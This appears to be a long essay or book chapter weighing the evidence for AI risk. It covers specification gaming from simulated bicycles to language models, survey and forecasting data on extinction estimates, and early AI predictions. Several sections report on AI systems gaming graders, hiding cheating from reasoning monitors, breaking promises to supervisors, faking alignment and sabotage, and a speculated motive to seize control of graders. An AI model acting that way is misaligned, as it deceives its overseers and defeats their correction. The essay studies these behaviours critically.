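The AI risk argument needs a reason to expect that a capable system would do something its makers didn't intend, and that reason has to persuade people who distrust the argument's proponents. The best candidate is specification gaming, in which a system meets its literal objective but defeats the purpose. It can happen with any optimizer, which is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. Wiener's war machine was imaginary, but there are now many real cases, some older than Bostrom's first paper on existential risk.

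People often can't measure exactly what they want, so they measure something that usually goes with it. A search for solutions then keeps whatever raises the measurement. Nothing in the search refers to the original purpose, so it also keeps any solution it finds that raises the measurement without serving that purpose, and this doesn't require malice or even understanding.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

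In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They worked at the University of Copenhagen and had no evident stake in whether AI is dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours those that bring more reward. A program rewarded only for reaching the goal might never reach it, so they also rewarded it for getting closer. At first they didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

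For example, suppose the program earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal, and it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, centred 1,000 metres from the goal.

| Part of the lap | Distance to the goal | Points, no penalty | Points, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,000 → 970 m | 30 | 30 |
| Second quarter | 970 → 1,000 m | 0 | −30 |
| Third quarter | 1,000 → 1,030 m | 0 | −30 |
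| Last quarter | 1,030 → 1,000 m | 30 | 30 |
| Whole lap | back where it began | 60 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, but seventeen laps earn 1,020, and the program can keep circling. If all points count equally, it should never go to the goal. If early points count much more than later ones, riding straight is better, because it earns a full point per metre and circling earns only about a third of a point. But wide circles are also easy to balance, so a program early in training can manage them before it can steer towards a goal a kilometre away.

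Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give such hints safely. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. When the program moves from s to a new situation s′, the extra reward should be

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. For the bicycle, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal, so it rises from −1,000 at the start to 0 on arrival. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the number of metres gained, which is negative when the bicycle moves away. This gives the last column of the table. The same happens around any loop that starts at s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and returns to s₀:

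[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. A trip from the start to the goal earns the same 1,000 extra points by any route, however many detours it includes.

If γ is less than 1, the extra rewards around a single loop may not sum to exactly zero. But over a whole ride, discounted to the start, they still add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the route (for an endless ride, this assumes the potential stays bounded). The hints therefore don't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, may make the wrong behaviour best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

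The proof shows that properly designed hints preserve the original objective, even if that objective is a mistake. If Wiener's factory owner, who asked for maximum output, added such hints, the owner would go bankrupt sooner. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common source of such mistakes in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often write reward functions that mix what they want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. The bicycle, for example, earned points for getting closer to the goal, although getting closer was only a means of reaching it.

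People can accept this mathematics without accepting the AI risk argument. Russell became one of the argument's best-known defenders, while Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

### Creatures, professors and central banks

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of blocks by letting the ones that moved best reproduce. Some creatures would have scored well by being tall and falling over, so Sims made each one settle on the ground before the test began. He also warned that creatures would evolve to exploit any error in the simulated physics that gave them free energy.

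Sims was later one of about fifty co-authors, led by Joel Lehman, of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such stories that first appeared in 2018. In one story, Charles Ofria wanted to keep digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying themselves there. In another story, a program earned points for producing output that matched a file of correct answers. It deleted the file and produced no output, which counted as a perfect match.

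Most of the authors were biologists and engineers who studied evolution in computers. Two of them, Jeff Clune and Frank Hutter, co-wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton, but many of the experiments were decades old by then. People contributed their most surprising stories, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often gaming happens. It does show that systems far simpler than a language model can exploit differences between a test and the goal it is meant to measure.

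People game measures too. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now use "Goodhart's law" for any measure that stops working when it becomes a target. The same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr pointed out in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them for research. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they corrupt it. Test scores, for instance, become a worse measure of a school once teachers teach to the test.

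None of these three men could have got the idea from the Extropians, who organized more than ten years later. Specification gaming passes the convergence test much better than correlation did, since correlation came down from one eugenicist to the next. The human cases differ from the bicycle, though, because professors already wanted promotion before anyone set up a reward system, so their behaviour doesn't show that a machine would acquire desires of its own. It does show that knowing what someone wants isn't enough to prevent gaming, because a professor who neglects teaching knows that the university hopes for better teaching.

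### Why a stronger search finds more exploits

Part of Goodhart's law is regression to the mean, which Galton described. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with what someone wants, and both follow a bell curve. If an option scores z standard deviations above the mean on the measure, its true value will on average be 0.9z standard deviations above the mean. The best scorer among ten options typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its true value falls short of that by about 0.15 on average. The best scorer among a million scores about 4.9 above the mean, and its true value falls short by about 0.5. A larger search therefore widens the gap between score and true value, but it still finds a much better option.

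The bicycle's problem was worse, because the program found behaviour for which the measure was almost unrelated to the purpose. If one plan in a thousand is an exploit that outscores every legitimate plan, a search that tries ten plans has a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A search that tries a thousand has a 63 per cent chance, and one that tries ten thousand is almost certain to succeed. Designers can fix the exploits they know about, but a stronger search can then find rarer ones.

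This arithmetic shows that more capable optimizers *can* find more exploits. They can also find better honest solutions, and if one of those scores highest, there is no reason to cheat. In practice, models' exploits have become more varied and sophisticated as the models have improved, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues also tested a way to reduce cheating. When a monitor catches a model cheating, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. On small models, this removed even some cheating that the monitor had missed.

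### Language models and their graders

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models. An automated grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the model's code. Models exploit graders much as the bicycle program exploited its points. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, put language models into four games with built-in loopholes that let them, for example, tamper with the reward or grade their own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without anyone telling them to.

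Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered specification gaming while training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to fabricate alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with no hidden bad behaviour so that false alarms lowered its score. Anyone who suspects that funders reward safety researchers for alarm is worried about a similar incentive.

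In these cases a model found a flaw in its test. It would be more worrying if training also taught models to pursue high scores in general. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that does what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while another copy got the reverse. The documents described only what each party liked, never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave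 both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results. If p₁ is the share of attempts that use single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and p₂ the share when the leadership does, the gap is

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

A positive gap means the model's output agrees with the grader. This scale allows fair comparisons between behaviors that start out rare and those that start out common.

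They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws), and two ways of assigning opposing preferences to each pair. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests the later versions weren't simply more suggestible.

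In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. But the late version was already breaking promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Documents about a grader that valued honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises.

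Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to cheat on programming tests, and both also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. For one style feature, the average shift towards what the grader liked rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues warn that the trend they report during training comes from a single run, and that most of their tasks were short and simple.

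Google has evidence of what happens when developers penalize cheating they can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental run in which a penalty for shortcuts affected this reasoning. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with cheating fell by 61 per cent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of how much there was, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 cases for every 100 cases of cheating at the start. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's cheating was mentioned there about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini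 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues have begun to work out why such habits spread. Their framework, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work everywhere, including working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of practice, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind gets 1,000 rounds if there are ten kinds, but only ten if there are a thousand. A habit that helps with every task gets all 10,000 either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in which thinking about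 reward can come to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it was very rare at first.

But variety also favours good habits that work everywhere, such as trying to understand what the user wants, which scores just as well when the grader is accurate. The prediction explains why models might learn general strategies, but whether those strategies are bad depends on how often graders reward the wrong thing.

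### What outsiders can repeat

| Evidence | Who produced it | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Randløv and Alstrøm | University researchers with no evident stake | All of it, on an ordinary computer |
| Højmark and colleagues | Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI | The method on open models, but not the o3 results |
| Google | The company that makes the model | The general design, but not this run |
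| Van der Weij and colleagues | Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research | The mathematics, and tests of its predictions on open models |
| Rosu and Wang | Published by Anthropic | Much of it, since the code is public |
| Hu and colleagues | Mostly researchers in a safety training programme, with one at Anthropic | Much of it, since the code is public and the models are small |

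Almost all the recent work comes from interested parties, but their interests differ. Apollo Research has more work if misaligned AI is a serious problem. OpenAI and Google have commercial reasons to want their models to look trustworthy, so their unflattering results are more credible than praise would have been. But admitting to problems in an old model without safety training, or in a small experiment, does them little harm.

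One outsider has tried to repeat Højmark's central result and did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It was a project for ARENA, a course that trains people for AI safety research, so its author had no obvious reason to want the attempt to fail. The code, documents and results are public.

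This doesn't refute the o3 result, since Olmo is a different model with different training. But Højmark and colleagues had already warned that a negative result in a new model could come from a poor set-up rather than a real absence. They needed many attempts to get the method working, and even then, a model they had deliberately trained to please users unexpectedly leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They blame that model's training, and they may be right. But if researchers can explain away negative results while counting positive ones, the method isn't yet a fair test. It would help to agree in advance on a check that a model has absorbed the documents, and then count any negative result from a model that passes.

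The evidence for simple specification gaming is much stronger. Anyone can take the penalty out of a bicycle simulation and see what happens, whatever they think of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. So this part of the AI risk argument does resemble statistics.

### From gaming a test to seeking power

A system can exploit a flawed measure without having a lasting goal. The bicycle program had only learned responses, with no goal that money, allies or a backup copy of itself could serve. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can keep earning high rewards without any concept of reward. Gaming alone therefore doesn't establish Carlsmith's third premise, which requires power-seeking.

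Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a case for the further step. It argues that current models already take unintended actions to score well, and that this increasingly looks like a general motive to do well in training and tests. The strongest version of the argument combines that observation with the experiments above. Varied training favours a general habit of pursuing the score, and ordinary training can't remove the habit because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader is right. Penalties for visible cheating may partly teach models to hide it. As models become more capable, they get more chances to influence the grading, as the evolved program did when it deleted the answers. If a model cared about its score and could secure it permanently by taking control of the grader, the people who might correct the grading would be an obstacle.

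This is better than arguing from what most possible goals would imply, because it identifies a particular motive and explains how training might produce it. But Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and its *Fitness-Seekers* says that such motives are "far from certain" to arise. One reason is that developers may be able to design training so that well-intentioned models score almost as highly.

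There is some evidence that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on real training tasks also pretended to be aligned and attempted sabotage. Britain's AI Security Institute then tried a similar experiment on open models. The models cheated consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the cheating more reliably than the misbehaviour that sometimes follows it.

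The best objection is that seeking a high score on the present task is very different from seeking power over the future. A model whose goal ends with the task has no reason to gather resources for next year. It may also be easy to control, because whoever controls the grader can change its behaviour. The promise-breaking experiment supports this. By the experiment's measure, the late version of o3 was more reward-seeking than the early version. But when it believed that honesty earned rewards, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time, less often than the early version under either belief.

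That kind of control works only while there is a grader and it grades correctly. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model may behave badly when nobody is checking, which could be very harmful if companies rely on it for important work. That harm would still fall far short of permanently disempowering humanity, which would require many systems to have goals that last beyond a single task, or to cause enough separate failures that people couldn't recover.

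The experiments so far provide little evidence about lasting goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. OpenAI likewise says that a model's reasoning about how people are checking it isn't harmful in itself and may be hard to classify as an end or a means. Anyone with an open model and enough computing power could try a more direct test, which would offer the model a lower score now in return for influence over how people grade or retrain it later. If models accepted more often after more training, even when nobody had ever rewarded that choice, this would be evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

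## Whether risk estimates are shaped by motive and selection

Researchers can show by experiment that a model cheats on its tests, but they can only estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and they lack most of the usual checks on such estimates. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Forecasters also get almost no feedback, and if extinction did happen, no one would be left to check their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1 per cent. If people are still around in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster will be 0.999/0.80, or about 1.25. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted both equally should then be only 56 per cent confident that the second was the better guide.

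Forecasters also don't agree on a model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difficulty with a die. If you know that one side has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and you can't narrow that range by thinking harder. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, not randomness, and suggests reporting both ends of the range. Anyone who has to give a single number must pick a point in that range, and their hopes, friends and employer can all affect the choice.

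### How worry could feed on itself

People who already fear AI are more likely to take up work on making it safe, so a high average risk estimate among safety researchers partly reflects who joined the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) suggests how strong such selection can be. Before the event, the audience put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The surveys also differed in wording and answer format and took place more than two years apart, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

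But selection doesn't make the worried people wrong, because people who study a danger may also know more about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how familiar they were with the ideas behind the worry. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Defenders will say that learning the arguments persuades people, while critics will say that only people inclined to believe the arguments bother to learn them. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the knowledge or the inclination came first.

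Funders' choice of questions could have a similar effect without anyone being dishonest. Open Philanthropy paid for two of the main studies of opinion on AI risk, a 2023 survey of AI researchers and a project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. The first point is not very reassuring, because money would also be easy to find if funders liked the answers. The forecasting project offers better evidence against funder influence, because it published a sceptical estimate of 0.12 per cent alongside the worried one.

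That project also found signs of deference. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters what news would change their minds. For both the worried and the sceptical, some of the most informative news would be that their own peers had changed their minds. The researchers think this is mostly sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. Although deferring is sensible for each person, a group whose members all wait for one another can keep an opinion that few of them would have reached alone.

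### What AI researchers say when asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

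| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Naming a particular route to disaster may make the disaster easier to imagine.

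Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The estimate was 17 years when respondents were asked for the year by which a chance would reach 50 per cent, and 34 years when they were asked for the chance by a given year. Grace and her colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk were almost a million times lower after they saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

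AI Impacts doubts that this last effect undermines the 5 per cent median. Someone who meant one in a million but wanted a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave figures far above 5. This is a good reply to the idea that everyone misunderstood percentages, but an answer of 5 per cent may still mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median researcher in 2019 put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 2 per cent, and it would be rash to read much into the difference between 2 and 5 per cent.

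Survey results may depend as much on who replied as on how they understood the question. A reader of Grace's illustrated online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. But the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median answer among people who had hardly thought about the subject was 5 per cent, the same as for everyone else. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that most demographic groups responded at similar rates.

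The median can't have been produced by AI safety enthusiasts being especially likely to reply, but it could have been if too few sceptics replied. In answer to a more general question about the effects of advanced AI, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If researchers who thought the chance smaller were less than 73 per cent as likely to reply as the others, the true share is below half and the true median is below 5 per cent. Response rates can differ by that much, since women replied at only 66 per cent of the overall rate. But even if researchers who thought the chance smaller were only a fifth as likely to reply, more than a fifth of all researchers would give such outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

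People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little. Grace and her colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are worried, as well as worry more because they have thought about it. Their 2024 paper also reports that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. That is hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, which puts the median for people who had thought more at 5 per cent.

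A larger survey seems to contradict this. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a University College London survey of AI researchers, conducted in summer 2024, that received more than 4,000 replies. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most of them are not concerned. When an open question asked about risks, only 3 per cent mentioned an existential one. The response rate was about 4 per cent, which leaves even more room for selection than in Grace's survey.

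The two results are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still answer an open question about AI's risks by mentioning false information, which is already spreading. An open question measures what is already on people's minds, while a request for a probability makes them consider something they may seldom think about. It would therefore be misleading to say either that most AI researchers fear extinction or that almost none do.

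### Motives on the other side

AI companies have financial reasons to prefer both low and high estimates. A low estimate helps keep regulators away, and a high one suggests the product is extraordinarily powerful. Motive alone is therefore a weak explanation, because a critic can use it to explain anything a company says. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and universities both gave a median of 5 per cent on the extinction questions. Those in industry gave extremely good outcomes a slightly higher probability, with a median of 12.75 per cent against 10 per cent in universities. If working for a company biases researchers, the effect in these anonymous answers is small, though executives speaking in public are under different pressures.

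AI experts expect more good from AI than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed both groups in April and May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of the experts, who included industry leaders, thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States overall during the next 20 years, against 42 per cent of the public. Experts may know more about AI, but people who expect great things of it are also more likely to work on it, and their careers and savings may then depend on being right. Critics see the same selection and self-interest in the safety movement. These are probably not the whole explanation, though, because superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, were the most hopeful group, at 69.8 per cent.

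AI researchers also have a profession to defend. Of those asked, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They may well be right about many of those concerns, but few professionals like being told by outsiders that their work could end in disaster.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics who study AI's present harms think the extinction story distracts from them. These critics would therefore welcome evidence that the risk is negligible, while people who have spent years on AI safety might find it awkward. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their reputations mainly on questions that closed within a couple of years, where predicting little change is often correct. That habit might mislead them about an unprecedented event, and if they wrongly dismissed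 extinction, nobody would be left to hold them accountable.

### What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether specialists and superforecasters could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants had incentives to share their best arguments and discussed them for four months, but neither side moved the other much. These were the median estimates for AI by 2100:

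| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Specialists were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, as one would expect if people tend to specialize in what frightens them. The gap was much wider for AI. Either selection is unusually strong among AI experts, they know something unusually hard to convey, or the lack of precedents gives people more room to disagree.

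Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. It chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had explained their reasons well. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement recommended people for a worried group of the same size. Participants exchanged arguments on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics also had preparatory reading that made the case for worry.

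After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each side could describe the other's position well.

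The definition of an existential catastrophe was very strict. It required either human extinction or, for at least a million years, a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. But the strict definition wasn't the main source of disagreement. When asked about a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the worried group gave a probability of 32 per cent and the sceptics 1 per cent.

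The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent might think that a certain event has a one-in-five chance of happening, and that the risk would be 6.2 per cent if it did and 29.7 per cent if it didn't. The average has to come back to the starting point:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

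Of roughly 250 ideas, one of the best was to ask whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't. Yet on average the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, and most of what divides the groups won't be settled by 2030.

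Much of the disagreement concerns speed. The worried group and the sceptics gave almost the same chance, 88 and 90 per cent, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. They put the chance of a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years, including ones that halved the population or made life miserable for most people, at 40 and 30 per cent. Several sceptics said they found even their own figures alarming.

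Judging by more recent forecasts, too, a typical superforecaster's low estimate of the risk probably doesn't come from thinking that powerful AI is impossible. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost any non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Participants also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters' ratings rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. However, these were different people from the 2023 participants, and neither question was about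 danger.

The 2023 groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group began with the idea that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. Both assumptions generalize from history, but history doesn't determine which one applies to AI. Longino's account of background assumptions fits this dispute well and helps explain why 80 hours of argument achieved so little, since most of the arguments were about what followed from the assumptions.

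### Telling bias from disagreement

An estimate of 20 per cent is about 170 times as high as one of 0.12 per cent, so at least one group must be judging the evidence badly. The gap doesn't show which group, or that anyone's judgment is motivated. People who argue in good faith often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. To show bias, a critic needs evidence that people's estimates depend on something unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

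In "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute, and Kaj Sotala found no tendency for forecasters to predict that human-level AI would arrive shortly before the end of their own expected lives. Such a pattern would have supported the old suspicion that futurists expect technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions and compared the dates with the forecasters' life expectancies where they could. The most common prediction, among experts and non-experts alike, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. That is soon enough to sound important and far enough away to protect the forecaster from embarrassment, though people may also choose such a date simply because they don't know.

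This was a fair test because the result could have gone against the movement Armstrong belonged to. But it concerned when AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, and a person who isn't hoping to live forever might still have reasons to exaggerate the danger.

Researchers could test whether joining a safety training programme raises people's risk estimates by recording applicants' estimates before selection, then later comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed out. The two groups would be similar at first, so if estimates rose only among those who got in, membership would be the likely cause. But members might have learned good arguments. To separate learning from motive, researchers could ask worried and sceptical people to assess the same experiment, with the result reversed at random. If worried people rated the method more highly when the result pointed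 to danger, and sceptics when it pointed to safety, both would be letting their conclusions affect their judgment of the evidence. Nobody seems to have published either test for AI risk. Clear bias would be a reason to give the estimates less weight, but it would not show that the risk is small.

### Comparison with Morton's skulls

Researchers could check Morton's measurements for bias because his skulls still existed. Lewis and colleagues remeasured them and found nearly all his figures accurate, without having to settle what Morton had wanted to find. An estimate of the chance of extinction can't be checked this way because there is nothing to remeasure. Another researcher can ask the same people again, or ask different people, but that only produces more opinions.

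By this measure, estimates of AI catastrophe are more exposed to bias than Morton's measurements were. They are closer to his opinions about how intelligent each people was. But even those opinions depended on the claim that larger heads went with greater ability, which Lee could test on living people, whereas the AI estimates depend on how machines that don't yet exist will behave and how governments will respond to them.

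Wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for predictions that AI will kill everyone than for Morton's ranking. Morton put people like himself at the top, whereas people who make these predictions expect to die too. However, they can still find it flattering to belong to the small group that saw the danger coming.

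## Which predictions came true and which failed

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from the result, but the people who make such forecasts have also made shorter-term predictions, some more than twenty years ago. A prediction should count only if it was written down before the event and was specific enough to be proved wrong. How much credit it deserves depends on what other people were saying at the time.

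Daniel Kokotajlo, who published *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story of AI's future, wrote that anyone who later cited his mistakes as evidence of bad judgment should produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021. This is too strict as a test of a prediction, because critics can show that a prediction was wrong without having made one themselves. It is a better test of a forecaster, because people who make no predictions avoid the risk of getting them wrong.

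### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and might destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. He mentioned a trend line that reached the atomic scale around 2035, but thought recent laboratory advances had overtaken it. His date was too early, and so was 2013, which he believed Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, was suggesting at the time.

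In 2001 he thought his small team could build a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code until it surpassed people. He expected this between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute set out to create a new programming language for this, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 he was still writing that a few brilliant people with the right theory might be enough. That period has passed, and the systems companies have since built draw little on this work.

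These examples come from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel thinks misaligned AI may deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He wrote the review because Yudkowsky had begun saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and people were believing this on Yudkowsky's authority.

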